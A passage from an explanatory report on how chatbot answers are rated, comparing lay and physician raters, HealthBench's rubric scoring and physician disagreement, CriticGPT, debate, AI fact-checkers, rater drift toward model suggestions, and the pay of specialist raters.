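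The specialists mostly disagreed about which answers were harmful, though. Of the 16 flagged answers, 15 had a flag from only one of the three specialists and the other had flags from two, for a total of 17 flags in 300 judgements. If the specialists had placed those flags at random, about one answer would still have received two. The lower usefulness scores are not clear evidence of agreement either, because the specialist who thought an answer harmful also scored its usefulness, and one very low score can pull down an average of three. The patients never had to say whether an answer was harmful. The result shows that they failed to mark down answers that usually only one of the three specialists thought harmful, which is less alarming than failing to notice answers that doctors agree are dangerous.

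### Different questions for different raters

Other researchers leave the medical judgements to clinicians. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, by Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google (2023), evaluated a medical model called Med-PaLM. Clinicians judged, among other things, whether its answers matched the scientific consensus, could cause harm or left out something important. Lay people judged whether the answers addressed the question and were helpful.

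The split exists because each group can judge something the other can't. A lay person can only guess whether the trimethoprim reply matches the medical consensus. But a clinician already knows what the words mean, and so is a poor judge of whether a worried person without medical training would understand the reply.

Recent studies divide the ratings between lay people and clinicians in much the same way. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how easy each answer was to understand, whether they would trust it and whether its tone was supportive, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy, style and precision of language.

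*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models than the earlier studies. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians rated the 90 answers for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated them for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easy they would be to act on. The raters didn't know which model had written which answer.

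The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models highly, with little difference between them. The physicians' preference may partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens (roughly 225 words), which may have lowered its ratings for completeness.

Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, lay people tended to put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. The researchers tested 45 correlations (five physician ratings against three lay ratings for each of three models), so a few could easily be due to chance. The lay group was also small and young, with an average age of about 25. But a trade-off between completeness and ease of reading is plausible,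 since exceptions and warnings make an answer longer and more complicated.

When lay raters score how much they trust an answer, their scores can be mistaken for judgements of its accuracy. A high score shows only that people would probably believe the answer, and a wrong answer is more dangerous if people believe it.

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) asked people with and without a medical background the same questions about simplified answers on diabetes. Average trust was almost identical, at 4.00 and 4.02 out of 5, but people with a medical background rated the answers much lower for ease of understanding (3.50 against 4.78). These figures deserve little weight because they come from 49 ratings by ten people, and the averages for ease are hard to reconcile. The overall average was 4.76, but it would have been about 4.65 if even five of the ratings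 had come from people with a medical background. Either that group supplied almost none of the ratings or one of the published averages is wrong.

### Chatbots, doctors and the length of their replies

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) published the best-known comparison of chatbots and doctors in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to patients' questions on a public forum. Health professionals rated the replies without knowing which were ChatGPT's, and rated ChatGPT's higher for both quality and empathy.

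The usual objection is that ChatGPT's replies were much longer. A doctor who answers strangers for free may write only two sentences, while a chatbot can just as easily write several paragraphs. Longer replies have more room for advice and sympathy, so the ratings may mainly show that raters prefer full replies to hasty ones.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy. The researchers found that the chatbot's replies contained more medical and emotional information and more praise for seeking help, were more clearly structured, and seemed less hurried. Part of the chatbot's advantage therefore came from content that its longer replies had room for. Participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless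 of who had written them.

Researchers can test the objection by making the replies equally long. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, told ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply to the same patient. The answers in Shekar and colleagues' study were also similar in length, and lay people still preferred high-accuracy AI answers to doctors' answers. So length can't fully explain lay preferences, although it may explain much of the gap that Ayers and colleagues found.

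Clinicians don't always prefer the longer reply. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. More than half involved drug interactions. The centre's physicians had answered each question, and a senior physician had approved each answer. Three doctors then compared these answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. All three preferred the physicians' answers, which were shorter. The least experienced doctor gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a median of 2.

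The study used ChatGPT 3.5, so it is weak evidence about current models. The three doctors also co-wrote the paper and may have recognized the centre's writing style. But the study does show that the result depends heavily on which doctors the chatbot is compared with. The Hannover physicians were doing their job and had a colleague checking their work, unlike volunteers on a forum.

More recent work still uses forum replies. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered health questions from Reddit, and assessors scored the answers on ten qualities. On each of nine qualities, at least 45% of the ratings for replies tagged as physician-written were negative. The chatbots did significantly better on every quality except the use of references. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient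 Communication*, found that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians', and that AI answers tended to be longer. Physicians matched or beat AI in some studies of specialized advice.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

Three doctors in Krichevsky and colleagues' study checked the same 70 chatbot answers for factual errors. The doctor with one year's experience found errors in 46% of the answers, the one with four years' in 33%, and the one with 23 years' in 56%, so seniority alone does not explain the differences. If doctors disagree this much, researchers need to know how far physicians agree before they use one physician's verdict to test lay raters.

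HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides by far the most data on this question. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria for judging the chatbot's reply. A language model generated most of the conversations from scenarios that physicians had described. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with 11 for a typical conversation.

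As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and a grader decides only whether the reply meets it. The points run from −10 to +10. The score is the total for the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the most points it could have earned. An invented rubric for the trimethoprim reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
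|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical help the same day | +10 | No |
| Warns against taking trimethoprim with methotrexate | +10 | No |
| Advises against using old antibiotics without asking a doctor | +5 | No |
| Uses language that a lay person can follow | +3 | Yes |
| Advises drinking plenty of fluids | +2 | Yes |
| Gives more than the recommended dose | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 points out of 30, or −10%. With the correct dose, it would earn 5 points, or 17%. A claim-by-claim check would give the corrected reply nearly full marks, but under this rubric the reply also misses points for what it omits. The grader doesn't need to think of methotrexate, because the physician who wrote the criteria already did.

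OpenAI normally uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. It also reports that physicians working without AI had the lowest scores in OpenAI's tests, and that by April 2025 physicians could no longer improve the newest models' replies by editing them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew more medicine, because a rubric with a dozen separate points favours a reply that covers everything, and a doctor who types a short answer will miss many of them.

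### How far physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each case consisted of one reply judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

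The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If they were all equally strict, they would agree by chance about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), and kappa would be about 0.36. This is lower than the 0.45 estimated earlier for OpenAI's InstructGPT raters, though those raters had a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's paper as reporting agreement of 55% to 75%. This lower range may come from a measure that gives rare "not met" verdicts as much weight as common "met" ones.

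Differences in general strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians hardly changed the disagreement rate. The choice of criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user left out relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in only 13.4%. Physicians seem to agree fairly well that a question has no settled answer, but less well on how a chatbot should reply to someone who hasn't said enough. In cases about emergency referrals, the kind of judgement that the woman with the leftover antibiotics depends on, they disagreed 25.8% of the time.

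Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas can't say how much of the rest is chance, because no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The format of the rating also matters. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), clinicians scored 150 answers about pregnancy from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The averages were so high that 98% of the answers passed, but agreement between individual clinicians was close to zero, partly because some marked more strictly than others. The scores were also bunched near the top, which lowers measured agreement just as rare errors lower kappa. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria leave less room for personal strictness, which may be why strictness explained so little there.

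Critics have focused on where the criteria come from. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians did not have to explain why one criterion should earn more points than another, or link it to medical evidence. A criterion may therefore reflect a physician's habit instead of a guideline. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from authoritative guidelines, which makes them easier to trace but limits them to questions that guidelines cover. *ClinConsensus* addresses the problem that a reply can collect points for meeting minor criteria. It uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than a minimum number of them.

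Nigam Shah, a researcher on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, was more positive. He said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that physician-written criteria are "a very good way to do such evaluations".

### What physicians' disagreement implies for lay raters

A lay rater can't be expected to agree with a physician more often than a second physician would. If two physicians agree on 78% of verdicts and a lay rater agrees with them on 70%, the lay rater's shortfall is the 8 percentage points between those rates, not the 30 points between 70% and perfect agreement. Studies that test lay people against a single medical verdict therefore count some of the physicians' own disagreement as lay error.

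Percentage agreement can also overstate how well a lay rater judges answers. Someone who marked every HealthBench criterion as met without reading the reply would agree with a physician 77.0% of the time, nearly as often as two physicians agree with each other (77.5%).

But in 1,000 typical cases, a physician would mark about 230 criteria as not met. Given the overall rates, a second physician would confirm about 118 of these (51%), while the person who never reads the reply would confirm none. A fair test of lay raters would therefore measure what share of a physician's "not met" verdicts they confirm and compare it with 51%.

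Averaging ratings can't remove errors that raters share, so it would do little to improve the ratings of lay people who have never heard that trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate. It should help more with physicians' ratings, because most physicians probably know of the danger.

Physicians can share a bias too. In Shekar and colleagues' study, the physicians who knew they were grading an AI gave it lower ratings, and a larger panel with the same knowledge would have done the same. Hiding the source is a better remedy for this bias than adding more physicians.

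### What lay raters can judge

Lay raters are better than clinicians at judging whether a patient can follow an answer. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study rated their understanding of doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for high-accuracy AI answers and 4.48 for low-accuracy ones. A doctor might not have noticed that the doctors' answers were harder to follow. Lay raters are also better judges of tone, such as whether a warning is frightening, though a clinician can say whether the warning is necessary.

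Lay people can also judge whether a reply addressed the question. The woman with the leftover trimethoprim asked how to take it, and any careful reader can see that the reply gives two different treatment lengths.

Lay raters can't confirm that the facts are right, that nothing important is missing or that the advice is safe. Their approval is weakest as evidence when the danger comes from something the answer omits. If they are asked to rate safety anyway, their ratings look like clinical judgements but mostly reflect how the answer reads.

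It is more useful to ask lay raters what they would do next. Shekar and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to follow the advice or see a doctor. Someone who read the trimethoprim reply in the woman's place would probably say they would take the tablets four times a day and wait a week. A clinician who reads that plan can see at once that it is dangerous, so the lay rater doesn't have to know this.

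## Tools, rubrics and specialists that support or replace non-expert judgement

A developer that doubts its raters' accuracy scores can give the raters a rubric written by specialists or an AI assistant to help them, or it can replace the raters with an AI system or paid specialists. Each option fixes a different weakness, and some introduce new errors.

### Criteria written by specialists

Non-expert raters can apply a specialist's rubric, just as a language model applies the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. Expertise is then needed for writing the criteria rather than for scoring. A rubric helps raters most in noticing what a response leaves out.

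Green beans preserved in jars need a pressure canner, because boiling water isn't hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism. A chatbot asked how to preserve them might wrongly say to boil the filled jars for half an hour, which sounds thorough. A food scientist can write the criterion "Says that the beans need a pressure canner", and anyone who can read the response can score it.

The rubric covers only the faults the food scientist foresaw. If a response recommends a pressure canner but says to cool it under a cold tap, which can spoil the jars' seals, the rater may have no criterion for that error.

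OpenAI's work on computer code suggests that written information helps raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to compare critiques of the same code. The contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug from the person who had planted or found it. However, a wrong description could also have increased their agreement.

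A written guide can still assume knowledge that its reader lacks. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave language models the full guidelines for datasets that experts had labelled in finance, law and biomedicine. Four standard models matched the experts' labels 84% to 87% of the time on whether a contract contained a certain type of clause, but only 43% to 47% of the time on which of seven functions a passage served in a court decision. Part of the gap arises because guessing succeeds more often with two options than with seven. But a careful reader can also check whether a contract contains a clause, while lawyers learn to recognize the function of a passage in a judgment. A rubric for lay raters should consist, as far as possible, of questions that a careful reader can answer without specialist training.

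Whether a rubric saves money depends on how many responses share a prompt. Suppose a specialist who earns $100 an hour spends 45 minutes on a rubric, which costs $75, and a generalist who earns $20 an hour then needs five minutes to score each response, which costs $1.67. If the specialist scored the responses directly, at ten minutes each, each response would cost $16.67. The two methods cost the same at five responses. A rubric therefore saves money on a test that a developer will run on every new model, but not on a real user's question with four responses, like those in Project Lily.

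Because every rater uses the same rubric, a mistake in it affects every score and doesn't show up as disagreement between raters. Having a second specialist read the rubric is a simple safeguard. In the Hindustan Times, Tallam advises correcting a rubric that turns out to have missed something essential and rechecking the earlier batches. Some projects are too disorganized for this. Victoria, the freelancer in Bianet's report, described rubrics that changed constantly and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them.

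### Critiques written by a model

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a response and explains what is wrong with them. A rater who doesn't know where to look for problems can start with the ones CriticGPT lists.

To train a critic model on known errors, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and tried to choose bugs that an existing critic model would sometimes miss. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a reward model on those ratings.

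Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular software libraries.

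CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

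The CriticGPT test most relevant to ordinary rating used ChatGPT training responses that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the response with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses.

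The real improvement is probably less than fourfold. The 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had criticized, which were presumably worse than average. If it criticized half of the "flawless" responses, the downgrades would be 12% of the total. The comparison also doesn't show that the downgrades were correct, since a rater who believed an error that CriticGPT had invented would have lowered the score too.

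### Debates in front of a non-expert

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a non-expert picks the winner. The idea is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, so a judge who follows the argument may reach the right answer without knowing the subject.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 48% and 76%.

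Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from single-turn debate on similar questions. Khan and colleagues' debaters argued over several rounds, and the judges could see which quotations really came from the story. The judges had no other access to the text, so almost anything the debaters quoted was new to them. Raters who check facts online, by contrast, can search for the evidence themselves.

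### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several kinds of help on a task close to ordinary rating. Crowd workers from Prolific checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, and the researchers scored them against labels from more carefully selected raters.

They also built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the checker's confidence.

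| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with crowd workers voting where its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with the crowd workers also seeing the checker's evidence | 91.3% |

Crowd workers improved the result even though they were less accurate than the checker overall. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowd's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's vote for those sentences reduced the number of errors by about 30.

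The researchers then varied what crowd workers could see of the checker's work on difficult sentences. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised the workers' average accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, not a significant difference.

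Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised workers' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The workers had read warnings that the verdict could be wrong, but these evidently weren't enough. A one-turn debate, in which the checker argued for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", did not help.

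The final increase in the table, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may not be entirely due to the evidence. The workers who saw it took part later, and some had already practised in earlier rounds. In a still later round, individual workers without help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the verdict and confidence made workers worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But workers in that last round, with and without help, averaged 13 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first, so taking more time may also have helped.

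The 62% threshold is a smaller concern. The researchers chose it because it worked well on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones, but a range of other thresholds also beat the checker alone.

### Drift towards the model's suggestion

In Jain and colleagues' study, a wrong verdict made workers less likely to choose the right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much suggestions influenced workers on a task with no single right answer. In that study, 410 crowd workers read quotes from community conversations, mainly about vaccine decisions in New York, and selected the themes that applied to each quote from a fixed list. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

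Workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's labels by 40% when workers saw no suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found the suggestions.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality accounts for some of the difference. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions and believed they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they hadn't stopped reading.

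The drift changed what the labels seemed to show. Unassisted workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York quotes, while workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4 also appeared to be a much better labeller when it was scored against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones.

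Some of the drift could be improvement, because a suggestion can remind a worker of a theme they overlooked in a list of 20. Schroeder and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not tell useful reminders from undue influence. Their finding is most worrying for developers who plan to use the labels to evaluate the model that made the suggestions. Agreement among raters also becomes hard to interpret, as it does when raters secretly consult the same chatbot.

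As a precaution, developers can ask raters to commit to a score before they see any suggestion. Keeping both the first and final scores then lets developers see how often the suggestion changed a rater's mind. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring a first decision reduced overreliance on AI advice.

### Claim checkers and the crowd

Wei and colleagues, who introduced F1@K in 2024, also built SAFE, an automated claim checker. It uses a language model to split a response into individual facts and checks each one with a series of Google searches. They ran it on about 16,000 facts that human annotators had already labelled for FActScore.

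SAFE and the annotators gave the same label to 72% of the facts. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and concluded that SAFE was right in 76 and the annotators in 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the human labels.

This is strong evidence that SAFE is cheaper, but weaker evidence that it checks facts better. FActScore's annotators had to judge facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. If a fact was true but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who correctly followed the instructions would have been counted as wrong.

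Specialist subjects are harder for automated claim checkers. In a 2026 study of scientific claims, Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared two checkers with annotators who had degrees in the relevant fields. VeriScore, which searches the web, agreed with the annotators on 69% of claims (kappa 0.27). OpenFActScore, which the researchers set up to check each topic against a single survey paper, agreed with them on 61% (kappa 0.05).

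VeriScore did almost as well as the annotators, who agreed with one another on 72% of claims. But the annotators relied mainly on web extracts that VeriScore had found, which probably brought their verdicts closer together. Those extracts included social media posts, so if a post was wrong, VeriScore and an annotator could both have accepted the same false claim.

The annotators also disagreed about which claims were worth checking, with a kappa of 0.29. An automated checker also has to select which claims to check before it can score each response, and it does this without anyone noticing.

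Machines do better on questions with a definite answer that raters find tedious to look up. Abu Ahmad and colleagues' citation checker looks for each cited publication in CrossRef, a database of scholarly works. It correctly identified whether the publication existed for 90% of 115 citations. But 10 of the citations to real publications had nothing to do with the concept they were supposed to support, a problem that checking for existence can't detect.

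### Small disagreements and large differences in error rates

An automated judge can agree with people most of the time and still give a poor estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2) judged whether a transcript and description of the video supported each claim.

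All three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7% of the claims. On samples of about 100 claims each, they agreed with two human annotators 80% to 95% of the time. But the share of claims they found unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, largely because it was more likely to call a claim overstated.

Most of the agreement came from the easy cases, which were the majority, as in the kappa example in the first section. Judges who agree on all the easy claims can still differ fivefold on how many of the rest are faulty, and a developer wants to know the number of faulty claims.

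The human check was also too small to rule out errors that the judge missed. One annotator reviewed about 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had called supported and agreed with all of them. But if 5% of the claims it passed were actually unsupported, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Only a few percent of claims in the set seem to be faulty, so an extra 5% would roughly double the number of faulty claims.

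### Automated judges and expert labels

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, tested four models on six datasets from finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched 67.8% of the experts' labels on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 56.7%. The paper describes the models as 32% to 43% behind human experts.

That description assumes that a single expert would match every label. Like HealthBench's physicians, one expert probably wouldn't, so the true gap between a model and one specialist could be much smaller.

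The 2025 follow-up by Tseng and colleagues used newer models and found only slight progress. Four standard models averaged 64% to 69% across five datasets. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to do a little better, but the difference was rarely statistically significant. Asking the standard models to reason step by step lowered their average scores.

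The researchers also had three models discuss their labels for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose and agreement between the models became almost perfect, but many of the labels they agreed on were still wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether or not it was right, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, sometimes abandoning correct answers. A GlobalLogic worker described much the same thing happening when raters met to settle their differences.

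These models are all several generations old, and the best current ones would probably score higher. Recent results are mixed because the studies tested different tasks. The newer judges in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's study did well when they were given the evidence, while Abu Ahmad and colleagues found only modest agreement when a checker first had to find evidence on a scientific subject.

### When the human labels are weak

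Developers usually test an automated judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This works poorly if the raters are often wrong. For true-or-false verdicts, if the raters are right with probability h, the judge is right with probability j and their errors are independent, they will agree with probability

hj + (1 − h)(1 − j).

The first term covers the claims that both get right, and the second covers the claims that both get wrong. The formula gives 69% for Jain and colleagues' individual crowd workers (75.1% accurate) and their AI checker (87.7% accurate). A perfect judge would agree with the same workers 75% of the time. A judge that had learned to copy the workers' mistakes could agree with them 100% of the time and so appear to be the most accurate of the three.

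An automated judge that agrees with non-expert raters 70% of the time could be poor, or it could be considerably better than the raters. Wei and colleagues investigated a sample of disagreements to find out which. This shows which side is right more often when they disagree, but it can't reveal errors that both make. For example, a confident tone might lead both the raters and a judge trained on their preferences to accept the same false claim, which would then never appear in the sample. To find such errors, someone better informed has to check some of the claims on which the judge and the raters agree.

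### The market for specialist raters

AI companies have increasingly turned to people with credentials. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok, as the company moved from generalist "AI tutors" to specialists. Mint reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors that year. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which draws on Bloomberg.

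Advertised pay varies widely. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* collected rates from Mercor's pages, and the news site Infobae reported Outlier's rates from an essay by Yale researcher Julián Posada.

| Work | Advertised or average hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Doctor, through Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
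| Doctor in the United States, through Outlier | Up to $180 | Infobae |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer, through Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer in any field | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Swahili work in Tanzania, through Outlier | Up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines, through Outlier | Up to $7.50 | Infobae |

Most of these figures are what recruiters advertise, and workers may earn less. Mercor reports an average of $111 an hour. taz's *Ausbeutung im Tech-Sektor* describes a doctoral student of literature in Brighton who wrote prompts for Outlier and rated the answers for correctness, concision and suitability. He started at about €14.30 an hour. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about €10.70 an hour overall.

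Many specialists do more than score responses. Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Outlier's cardiologists devise complex heart cases, review an AI's reports on them and rank its responses. Specialists who set the problem already know what a good answer should contain, so they don't have to judge an unfamiliar response without preparation.

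Limited evidence suggests that specialists also faced tighter deadlines. Victoria was a communications expert, and her client cut her time per task. Infobae also reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, almost all of whom described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work returned under another name at $16 an hour.

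None of these accounts includes how many minutes a doctor or lawyer gets to judge a response. Pay has been falling even though Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that AI laboratories want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, perhaps because the shortage affects only certain professions. Clients have more reason to limit reviewing time when each minute costs more. At Mercor's average rate, 15 minutes cost about $28, and the 50 minutes that OpenAI's code reviewers typically took would cost about $93.

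Specialists can miss errors even when they have plenty of time, as OpenAI's code reviewers did. Developers also cannot count on specialists staying ahead of the models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge, told reporters that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

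### Cost, coverage and remaining error

The costs below come from studies of different tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The estimate for raters who see AI evidence assumes pay of $20 an hour and uses the number and speed of ratings in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Having crowd workers vote on every sentence would cost about $4.40 per sentence. Sending them only the least certain 15% would cost about $1.30 per sentence, averaged over the whole set, plus the cost of running the AI checker.

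| Method | Approximate cost | What it covers well | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes a rubric, generalist scores | $75 per prompt and $1.67 per response, in the example above | Known omissions and known dangers | Anything the specialist didn't foresee |
| Raters see AI evidence on uncertain sentences | $1.30 per sentence, plus computing | Facts that a web search can settle | Errors the AI makes confidently, which never reach a rater |
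| Automated claim checker | $0.19 per response | Large numbers of separate factual claims | Omissions, poor sources and specialist subjects |
| Specialist rates the response | $28 for 15 minutes | The whole response, including what it leaves out | Differences of opinion, haste and gaps outside a narrow field |

Specialists are too expensive to rate every response, but they can test the cheaper methods. Running a checker such as SAFE on 10,000 responses would cost about $1,900. For another $5,600 or so, specialists could spend 15 minutes on each of 200 responses that the checker had approved. If they found serious faults in 10 of them, the developer could estimate that about 5% of all approved responses had such faults, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%. This estimate is reliable only if the 200 are chosen at random from the approved responses. If specialists see only the responses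 that the checker flagged, they can correct its false alarms but can't find the faults it missed.
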